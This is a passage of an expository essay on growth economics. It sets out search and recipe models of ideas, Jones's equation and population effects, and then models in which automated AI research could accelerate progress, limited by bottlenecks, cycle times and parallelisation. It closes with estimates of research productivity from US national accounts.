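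Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in N draws, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58. The expected number is 7.5 after 1,000 draws, 9.8 after 10,000 and 12.1 after 100,000. Rescher's rule that first-rate discoveries rise only with the logarithm of total effort therefore holds in this model, if "first-rate" means better than everything before. The rule covers only the number of discoveries, while the level of technology also depends on how much better each one is. The same formula accounts for Kortum's patents. If inventors patent only techniques that set records, and the total number of draws grows exponentially, the logarithm of that total rises by the same amount every year, so the number of new patents per year is constant on average.

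How much each record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly the chance of a draw falls as its quality rises. In a thin, exponential tail, each extra unit of quality cuts the chance by the same factor, so each record beats the previous one by a fixed amount on average. If that amount is one unit, the best of N draws has a quality of about ln N + 0.58, which is 7.5 after 1,000 draws, 9.8 after 10,000 and 12.1 after 100,000. Every further 2.3 units take nine times as many draws as researchers have already made. This is the strong version of the difficulty claim, and exponentially growing research then brings only linear progress.

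In a fat (Pareto) tail, the chance that a draw exceeds quality x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is a constant, so doubling x always divides the chance by the same number. Each record beats the previous one by a constant percentage on average (provided a is above 1). A tenfold increase in draws multiplies the best by a constant, so exponentially growing research brings exponential progress. With a = 2, the best of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws averages about 56, 177 and 560, rising by a factor of about 3.2 each time.

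The Pareto case gives Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = *a*. The best technique, *A*, is proportional to the total number of draws to the power 1/*a*, so the total must rise by about *a* per cent to raise *A* by 1 per cent. Since the total is proportional to *A*^*a*, the effort needed for the next 1 per cent is too. The fishing-out effect in Kortum's model therefore comes from the thinness of the tail, which *a* measures.

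Kortum's model also allows past research to improve the distribution that researchers draw from, but the patent data limit how strong this effect can be. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* points out that patents per researcher would not have fallen if the effect were very strong. Firms kept hiring researchers despite the fall, which makes sense if patents were becoming more valuable. They probably were, because an invention that cuts costs by 5 per cent saves more money in a larger economy.

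### Recipes and ingredients

There is no obvious reason why ideas should have a Pareto tail. Jones is uncomfortable assuming one, because economists usually explain Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes and incomes, as the result of exponential growth.

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman published a model in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones that they can cross again. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells his example of Thomas Edison, who got the idea of a domestic lighting network by combining his electric lamp with the existing system for distributing gas. If a combination can include or leave out each old idea, 10 ideas make 1,024 combinations and 40 make about a trillion. In Weitzman's model, there are soon so many combinations that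 growth is limited by people's ability to work through them. How fast the combinations multiply then has almost no influence on the growth rate.

Jones combined this with Kortum's search. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, researchers know the quality of every recipe that N ingredients can make, which amounts to 2^N draws, and they use the best. With an exponential tail, the best of 2^N draws is about 0.69N + 0.58, which gives 7.5 for 10 ingredients, 14.4 for 20 and 28.3 for 40. The best recipe still improves only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, as in the ordinary search, but that number is exponential in N, so the improvement is proportional to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does technology. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof supposedly objected to Romer that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. This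 is consistent with the model, because in a thin tail very good recipes are extremely rare.

The result depends on how thin the tail is.

| Tail, from thinnest to fattest | Best recipe if the number of recipes tried grows exponentially | Best recipe if the number of ingredients grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | logarithmic growth | linear growth |
| normal | square root of time | exponential growth |
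| exponential | linear growth | exponential growth |
| lognormal | slower than exponential | faster than exponential |
| Pareto | exponential growth | much faster than exponential |

Jones still has to make an assumption about the tail, but a weaker one, since steady exponential growth now needs a tail in a range that includes the normal and exponential distributions, which are at least common. Romer's original model also corresponds to a particular tail, one so fat that a constant number of draws per year gives exponential growth. Jones calculates that such a tail would make firms far more unequal in size than they are, and he treats it as a curiosity.

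Jones's own model has a more serious difficulty, which is the amount of work researchers must do to evaluate recipes. With 40 ingredients, the forty-first adds a trillion new recipes, and the forty-second adds two trillion. Jones assumes that the effort needed to evaluate an ingredient changes only as a power of N, while the number of recipes it adds doubles each time. If researchers had to test recipes one by one, the model would give the same logarithmic result as ordinary search. The assumption is reasonable if they can rule out whole classes of recipes without trying them, as a cook can rule out ice cream with meat in it. How far scientific understanding allows this is an empirical question, and in the combinatorial argument Jones assumes that it allows enough.

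The patent record gives some support to the combinatorial version. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each a large proportional gain. In Jones's model, these proportional gains shrink, so the flow must rise exponentially to keep growth steady. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. He also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. These counts are weak evidence about ideas, though, because they also rise when firms and universities get more credit for filing and publishing.

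Researchers can also choose which ideas to combine. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often than combining similar ones, but improves technology more when it works. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, but it also helps rivals overtake an invention sooner, which leaves its owner less time to profit from it. Under some conditions, firms therefore aim for more distant combinations as they begin to automate research, and for closer ones once automation passes a certain point.

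### Dependence on population

Long-run exponential growth requires research effort to keep growing in all the versions with β above 0 and in Jones's combinatorial model, where the number of ingredients grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, starts from the property that Romer emphasised, that everyone can use an idea at once. More people can therefore produce more ideas without having to divide them into smaller shares.

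Research effort can grow faster than the population for a while if a rising share of people do research. If 1 per cent of a population are researchers and that share grows by 3 per cent a year, everyone will be a researcher after about 154 years. A country's growth may therefore be well above the rate it can sustain. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) argued that rising education and research intensity had put the United States in this position. Work by Jones and John Fernald published in 2014 found that up to 75 per cent of the previous 50 years' growth might be temporary in this sense, according to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. If the share is 75 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year would fall to 0.5 per cent once education and research intensity stop rising, even if the population keeps growing as before.

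A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. Suppose that technology is growing at 2 per cent a year, λ = 1 and β = 2, and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 per cent a year. All future research then adds up to 100 years of work by the present workforce, so technology can never become more than √5, or about 2.2, times as good as it is now. A constant workforce would reach that level in a century and continue to improve on it. Even with β = 0, as in Romer's model, a workforce shrinking at this rate could never raise technology above about 7.4 times its present level.

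Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) concludes that if world population declines instead of levelling off, living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Its abstract notes that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. The arithmetic is sound, but the result concerns the very long run and assumes that only people do research.

Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, offers a different explanation for why growth did not rise with the number of researchers. A larger market supports more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own researchers to keep improving. If the number of researchers rises from 100 to 1,000 and the number of products from 10 to 100, each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. Young mentions contraceptives, where a wider choice makes the average consumer better off but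 also creates more technologies to improve. In Young's model, unlike in Jones's, a constant population can sustain exponential growth. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using data for a whole economy, because in both of them total research rises while growth does not. Within a single product, however, Young's implies constant research productivity and Jones's implies a decline, which is why Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies.

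### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Jones's equation has a steady state in which ideas get harder to find while growth remains exponential. If research effort stops growing, the percentage growth rate declines but progress continues. The equation therefore doesn't support the common view that progress will end because ideas are getting harder to find.

Rapid progress can also cause research productivity to fall. With λ = 1, research productivity in Jones's equation is δ/A^β, so it falls β times as fast as the technology improves. It would not fall at all in a field that nobody works on. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much.

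Whether growth slows in practice depends on where more research effort could come from. Jones points to talented people who have not yet been employed as researchers, many of them in China and India, and to women whom barriers kept from becoming inventors. Employing them could raise the number of researchers for decades even if the world's population stopped growing, although this source is finite too. He also mentions that AI might assist or replace human researchers. Research effort would then depend on computers and the quality of the software, and growth could stop depending on population.

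## Growth models in which results speed up further research

Jones's equation takes the number of researchers as given. In another family of models, research effort grows with technology, so each result increases the effort available for further research.

### Technology, people and ideas

For most of history, those means were people. Better farming fed more of them, and a larger population had more ideas, including ideas about farming. Michael Kremer (1993) turned this loop into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until the extra people have eaten up any gain in output, so population follows technology. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to have a new idea, and that everyone can use it. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, and so is the growth rate of population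 itself:

dP/dt = kP².

The growth exponent p is 2, and each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. According to Ord's summary, he found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The rounded figures in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) show the pattern for the past two thousand years. The last column shows how long each doubling would have taken if Kremer's rule had held exactly from the year 0.

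| Year | World population | Years to double | Years under Kremer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 | 550 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 | 275 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 | 138 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 | 69 |

On average, each doubling took about 44 per cent as long as the one before, so growth accelerated slightly more than the rule requires.

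Because a curve that fits doesn't prove that more people caused more ideas, Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If he was right, regions with more people should have made more technical progress while isolated. By about 1500, the joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches his prediction, but there are only five cases, and a large continent has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

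*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a similar curve to total world economic output since 10,000 BC. Its model included random shocks, so a plague or a run of inventions could shift the whole later path. The fit again gave faster-than-exponential growth, with output going to infinity around 2047 in the median case. Roodman took this as a sign that such an economy is unstable, not as a forecast. His result is not independent of Kremer's, because for most of that period output estimates are little more than population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

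The loop weakened in the twentieth century. Under Kremer's rule, a population that took 40 years to double from 3.2 billion would double again in 20 years, then in 10, and would become infinite by 2040. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Once technology had raised incomes well above subsistence, families chose to have fewer children, and further gains raised living standards instead of population.

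People kept having ideas, but better technology no longer increased the population. Without that link, research effort is again set outside the model, as in Jones's equation, and the growth exponent for a constant population drops to 1 − β. The fall in birth rates is therefore enough to explain the end of the historical acceleration, without assuming that ideas began getting harder to find at a faster rate.

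### Machines in place of people

Machines could restore the link from more ideas to more researchers, which is missing when people have fewer children as they get richer. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a 2021 proposal by Tom Davidson in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. The version researchers now discuss most resembles Good's scenario but involves only software. AI systems do AI research, and each improvement to the software enlarges the research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets out this mechanism and names computing power for experiments and training data as inputs that could slow it.

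To put the loop into Jones's equation, let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the amount of research work that one unit of computing power can do. If C is the computing power available for research and AI systems do all the work, then research effort is

L = CA.

With the same computers, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

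The growth exponent with computing power held fixed is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It was 1 − β when the number of researchers was fixed, so the feedback adds λ. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the return to research r = λ/β is above 1.

Two examples, both with λ = 0.6, show what happens on each side of this line. With β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and p is 0.85. In both, efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, which would double it about every eight months if the rate never changed. The table shows how many years each thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes.

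| Improvement in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first thousandfold | 5.0 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| second thousandfold | 2.5 | 6.9 | 34.5 |
| third thousandfold | 1.25 | 6.9 | 97.5 |

With r = 1.2, each thousandfold increase in efficiency takes half as long as the last, and efficiency would become infinite after ten years. With r = 0.8, each thousandfold increase takes almost three times as long as the last, but progress never stops.

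Forethought illustrates the dividing line with an example. A system has accumulated 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output a year, of which it reinvests a tenth. Its cumulative input therefore grows by 2 units a year, or 1 per cent. Once cumulative input reaches 400, growth of 1 per cent takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep the growth rate steady. If output has instead risen to 80, cumulative input grows by 2 per cent. The number r is how many times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, so r is 1 if output reaches 40 and 2 if it reaches 80.

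Kremer's loop has the same form, with the amount of food that technology can produce in place of computing efficiency. He assumed β = 0, but if population rises in proportion to technology, growth accelerates whenever λ > β.

The equation L = CA assumes that AI workers are interchangeable with human ones, and it includes their number but not their quality. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research time to become more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if only the total amount of labour matters, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which he finds implausible. If he is right, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher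 may add much less than the equation implies, and a model that counts only copies could overstate the feedback.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI systems may also take over only part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another, so progress depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. The economist William Baumol had described the same effect in whole economies. As farming became far more productive, food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Overall growth then depended more on activities that had improved less.

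Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, 90 of them spent on tasks that AI can do. If AI does these tasks instantly, the project takes 10 days, and better AI shortens it further only by taking over some of the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half of the remaining work every year, the 10 days shrink to 5, then to 2.5, and research speeds up exponentially even though people are always needed. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can also sustain exponential growth in the model of Aghion and his co-authors.

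Tadepalli applied this model to AI research, with computing power in place of other machinery. He distinguishes efficiency, which is the amount of work a unit of computing power does on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power can raise research output only to

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

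times what the human researchers would produce alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. It is 0 in the example of the 100-day project, and Tadepalli uses 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible speed-up, σ = 0 | Highest possible speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 370 |
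| 99 per cent | 100 | 134,000 |

The size of the bottleneck depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.61, research could speed up by up to several hundredfold while people still do the last tenth of the tasks, which would be enough to transform the field. But the speed-up has a finite limit for any fixed α, so greater efficiency alone can't keep research accelerating.

Beyond some point, making AI more capable doesn't speed up research unless computing power also grows. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 9,000. Once AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the laboratory has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers fully at work. If AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks too, output stays the same, because the laboratory must spread the same computing power over more tasks.

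A lasting acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1. One is the return to research defined above, applied to efficiency. The other measures how fast research raises the ceiling that human tasks impose. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the efficiency return is above 1, but with σ = 0.61, growth would keep accelerating only if each doubling of AI technology also removed at least a fifth of the tasks that people still had to do. When Tadepalli calibrated both returns to recent AI progress, 49 per cent of his simulations produced a lasting acceleration.

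In his model, growth can go to infinity even though people always do some of the research, so a human bottleneck doesn't rule out an explosion. But fully automating research is not enough to cause one, because efficiency must also improve fast enough. The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what they need for experiments and for training new models, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop the process.

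### Several feedback loops at once

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chip factories. Forethought adds the returns of these feedback loops. If software had a return of 0.7 and chip design a return of 0.5, neither would accelerate by itself, but together they would, because their sum of 1.2 is greater than 1. Each doubling of chip performance or software efficiency enlarges the workforce that improves the other.

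Unlike research, building more factories doesn't require new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the fishing-out effect doesn't apply. Scarce raw materials could still make each robot more expensive, although Forethought points out that innovation has more than compensated for such shortages in the past. This loop is the most likely of the three to have a return above 1, but the construction work takes time.

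*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general version with many research sectors. Ideas get harder to find in this model, but research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better chips help programmers, and better software helps chip designers. Alongside this technological feedback loop, the model includes an economic one, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

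When the technological loop is slightly too weak to sustain the growth rate, the economic loop can make up the shortfall. In the software model above, growth slows down when r = 0.8. But if each doubling of efficiency also brings in enough money for 19 per cent more computing power, research effort rises by a factor of about 2.38 instead of 2, which is just enough to hold the growth rate steady. If the money buys more computing power than that, the growth rate rises.

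Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, growth reached infinity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and doesn't show when or whether it will happen. The six-year result also depends on the estimated returns holding far outside the range of the data. The authors find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Tadepalli derives the same kind of condition for capability.

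The strength of the economic loop has to be measured, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback as future work. The loop may be weaker in practice than in theory, because extra revenue buys more computing power only as fast as suppliers can provide chips and electricity, and investors may want the money back.

Links between organisations can have the same effect as links between sectors. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can accelerate together even though none of them could do so alone. Suppose that, after allowing for rising difficulty, each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Either laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, since 0.7 is less than 1, but together each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so the gains grow. An estimate of the return to research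 from a single company's records could therefore miss part of the feedback.

### The time each cycle takes

In most of these models, every improvement immediately contributes to further research. Ord showed that their results depend heavily on this assumption and on the exact form of the equation.

With the usual formula, dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling is shorter than the previous one by a constant factor. In the example with r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 15 years in total.

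Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

Now the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, and the doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on. Because the growth rate keeps rising without limit, A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date because the doubling times have no finite sum. In general, the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A, so A reaches infinity only if this integral is finite. An equation like Ord's could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they help one another a little.

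This distinction matters less in practice than it may seem, because both equations must fail long before 15 years have passed. By then, A would have doubled about 1.8 million times under Ord's equation, which no real technology could do.

His point about the time each cycle takes matters more in practice. An AI system can't help design its successor's successor until someone has designed, trained and tested the successor. Suppose that each cycle adds A² to A, starting from A = 2. If the gains fed back continuously, with A² as the rate of progress per year, A would become infinite after six months. If each cycle takes a year, A stays at 2 for the first year, then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in successive years. A remains finite however long the process continues, because a finite number of cycles can only add a finite amount.

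Ord proved that A goes to infinity in finite time only if the durations of all the trips add up to a finite total and A grows beyond any limit as the trips continue. If the trips don't get short enough, A won't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain per trip.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on computer chips, and that the speed of chips doubles after two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the process reaches infinity after four years. But suppose that no new generation of chips can take less than three months. After three and three-quarter years, the doublings stop speeding up, and from then on chips improve 16-fold every year. This is still far faster than Moore's law, but it is ordinary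 exponential growth. (The example also leaves out the growing effort that each doubling of chip density has required.)

Ord expects something similar for AI. The loop takes seconds if it rewrites the program that manages an AI system's work, months if it trains a new model, and decades if it develops a new way of printing chips. Very short loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and would accelerate while automation shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as the technology approached its limits.

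This makes the difference between p above 1 and p = 1 less important than it appears in the models. A company whose research ran ten times as fast would make a decade of progress every year even if progress never accelerated again. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will go to infinity, because that depends on how the curve continues. Measurements of the return to research are still informative about whether progress will speed up over the next few doublings, which is what most people want to know.

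### Temporary acceleration

Burtsev combined the delay with the possibility that research gets harder at an increasing rate. His comparison of feedback with difficulty takes the form of a single ratio,

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the boost that a small gain in AI capability could give to later research, and χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing, training and deployment in the next system. Burtsev uses σ for how fast further progress gets harder, not for substitution between tasks. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

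Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so to compare his ratio R with the earlier condition, we take the logarithm of A in the equation with L = CA. The feedback is then λ and research gets harder at rate β, so R becomes λ/β, which is the return to research, r. His condition R > 1 therefore generalizes r > 1 to cases where the feedback and the difficulty can change.

More spending on research does not change R, because it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally. The speed of progress alone therefore does not establish whether AI research has become self-amplifying. Spending also cannot make the amplification arbitrarily fast. If each cycle takes time τ, the effect of an improvement can grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least ten months to double, however many computers the laboratory buys. With a three-month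 cycle, the minimum would be five months.

In Burtsev's main example, capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. Research gets harder without bound as capability approaches that limit. As AI systems improve, more of their contributions survive into the next system, so χ rises at first. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 at a capability of 0.2, and falls to about 0.74 by a capability of 0.5.

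The amplification is brief and mild, but the feedback as a whole has a large effect. Without feedback, capability takes 24 years to reach 0.5, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence, and 96 years to reach 0.8, which he labels superintelligence. With a = 3, it takes 12.9 and 24.7 years. Feedback helps even when R never exceeds 1, as with a = 0.5, where the times are 21.4 and 74.1 years. With a = 15, capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in less than six months.

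These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys and states that no data yet determine the values of a, the rise in χ, or the shape of the limit. The example does show that acceleration can end even if estimates of the earlier returns were correct. Forethought expects any accelerating process to end eventually, because r falls below 1 as the technology approaches physical limits. A new approach to AI could move the limit outwards and start another period of acceleration. How often this could happen depends on how many new approaches remain, which Chollet and Kurzweil disagree about.

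### Limits on parallel research

The workforce in these models can grow a millionfold within a few years, and Jones's equation accounts for this only through the constant exponent λ. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they would do what was previously a year's work in a little over two hours. Economists have estimated λ from much smaller changes in the number of researchers, and those data don't show that the same exponent holds for a millionfold increase.

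Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and put the results together. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

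He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is either the actual effort or the amount that this technology can handle, whichever is smaller. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once would raise the limit, as would software that coordinates large teams of AI agents.

Automation then has three possible outcomes. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, growth accelerates if r > 1, as before. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth still accelerates, but less. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising indefinitely. As a rough illustration, suppose the example with r = 1.2 had such a limit. Each doubling of efficiency would double the AI workforce, but growth would keep accelerating only if the number of researchers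 who can usefully work at once rose by more than 78 per cent with each doubling.

Trammell argues that AI research is no exception, because no company could have enough chips to try everything at once and keep what works. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far more than anyone could store, let alone test. Some calculations in training also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. This waiting is one physical reason for the minimum cycle time in Ord's argument.

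Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI systems have the advantage Yudkowsky pointed out, that new copies don't need years of training, and they can also share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump in the number that can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, although he thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI systems more varied than human teams.

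Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. If AI software has improved more slowly than the research effort behind it has grown, his model, like the standard one, predicts no explosion from software alone. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but in his model the outcome also depends on how fast the limit on parallel work is rising, which no one has measured yet. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Because all the groups would start from the same point, the experiment could distinguish the progress lost by working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder.

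## Evidence from national accounts and company records

All the growth models above depend on β, the rate at which proportional gains get harder. Economists have tried to estimate it for whole economies, where records of output and research spending go back many decades.

### Research productivity in the whole economy

For the United States, Bloom and colleagues measure research output as the average growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade since the 1930s. They measure effort as the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly spending on research and development (R&D), but it also includes software, books, music and films.

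It matters that they divide research spending by wages and not by prices. Suppose a country always employs 1,000 researchers and its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, as Romer's model predicts. Wages rise at the same rate, so research spending also grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation. Anyone who divided growth by inflation-adjusted spending would conclude that research productivity was falling, although 1,000 researchers were still producing the same growth. Dividing spending by wages gives 1,000 researchers every year.

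By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year, halving every 13 or 14 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort. Slower growth accounts for a factor of only 1.8, so research productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if growth had not slowed. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when growth recovered for a while, but otherwise fell throughout the period.

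In Jones's equation with λ = 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* gives an estimate of around 3 for the US economy. With research productivity falling 5.1 per cent a year, this implies TFP growth of about 1.7 per cent a year. The return to research, r, is then about a third, so doubling cumulative research effort raises TFP by 26 per cent. If AI research had the same return, handing all of it to AI systems would not produce self-sustaining acceleration, which requires r above 1.

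Bloom and colleagues assume that researchers don't get in one another's way. If they do, part of the fall in research productivity comes from crowding. The fall shrinks from 41-fold to about 19-fold with λ = ¾, and to about eightfold with λ = ½. The return to research hardly changes, however, because a lower λ lowers the estimate of β by nearly the same proportion.

The estimate has other weaknesses. TFP can grow without new ideas when workers move to better firms. Americans also use ideas from other countries, but the effort figure omits the research done there. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Graduate earnings would then understate the rise in the price of talent, and the calculation would overstate the rise in effort. The authors repeated the calculation with output per person in place of graduate earnings and got similar results.

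Much of the research of the 1930s may have gone unrecorded because it took place in workshops rather than R&D departments. This could exaggerate the rise in effort, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For effort to have stayed flat, unrecorded research in the 1930s would have to have been 22 times as large as recorded research, even if today's figures are complete.

To test Young's explanation, that the number of products grows with the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues also looked at companies listed on US stock exchanges. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies in their sample, by an average of about 10 per cent a year, which halves it every seven years. They consider these data less reliable than their case studies of single technologies, but the companies cover a much wider range of industries. Research productivity fell about twice as fast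 within companies as in the whole economy. New companies and products may make up for part of the decline in old ones, which would explain the difference.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

All of these figures measure progress in percentages. Philippon tested whether TFP grows exponentially.

He imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, who know US TFP from 1947 onwards. George expects it to keep growing by a constant percentage and Daniela by a constant amount. Both curves fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, so we need later data to judge between them. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the yearly increase has averaged 0.0245. If TFP had risen by exactly that amount each year, it would have reached 1.88 in 1983, and George would have predicted 3.54 for 2019 and Daniela 2.76. The actual figure was close to Daniela's forecast and far below George's.

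Philippon then repeated the exercise for every year since 1900, letting both forecasters update their estimate of the trend as new data arrived. For the United States, George's typical error was about a quarter larger than Daniela's on 10-year forecasts and 44 per cent larger on 20-year forecasts. Daniela also did better in each of the 23 countries for which he had long records. Taiwan is a particularly clear case because its TFP rose in nearly a straight line between 1955 and 2017, and the rise was fivefold, large enough for the two forecasts to differ widely.

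The forecasters' disagreement is about feedback. If growth is exponential, an extra improvement today makes all later improvements larger. Philippon calculates that if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, output per hour today would be twice as high under exponential growth but only about 15 per cent higher under additive growth. He finds the doubling implausible. He also objects to a common example of feedback, in which a better microscope helps researchers discover new medicines, because the chain of advances ends there unless the medicines also help people build better microscopes.

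When TFP grows linearly, output per hour rises faster than TFP, because companies invest more as technology improves. If capital earns 30 per cent of income, as Philippon assumes, doubling TFP eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold. People's incomes therefore rise by larger and larger amounts, although the percentage growth rate tends towards zero.

The straight line also depends on how one defines technology. Philippon's measure of TFP includes the effect of better education, and without that effect the line bends slightly downwards. Another common definition treats technology as multiplying only labour. Technology then equals TFP raised to the power 1.43, so if one follows a straight line, the other follows a curve.

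The line does not continue into the distant past either. US TFP rose by about three times as much per year after the early 1930s as it had since 1890, when electric power and the combustion engine came into wide use. British income figures suggest earlier increases in the slope around 1650 and 1830. These are less certain because Philippon has no record of hours worked for that period and infers TFP from income per person. The annual gain at the start of each period was 0.35 per cent of the existing level in 1650, 0.82 per cent in 1830 and 3.3 per cent in 1930. Progress therefore accelerated over these centuries in a few large jumps. The additive model describes growth between these jumps and gives no reason to expect that they have ended.

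The additive model, together with the growth in research effort, supports the strong version of the difficulty claim for the past ninety years. TFP rose by roughly the same amount each year, but each year's gain took, on average, about 4 per cent more research effort than the previous one.

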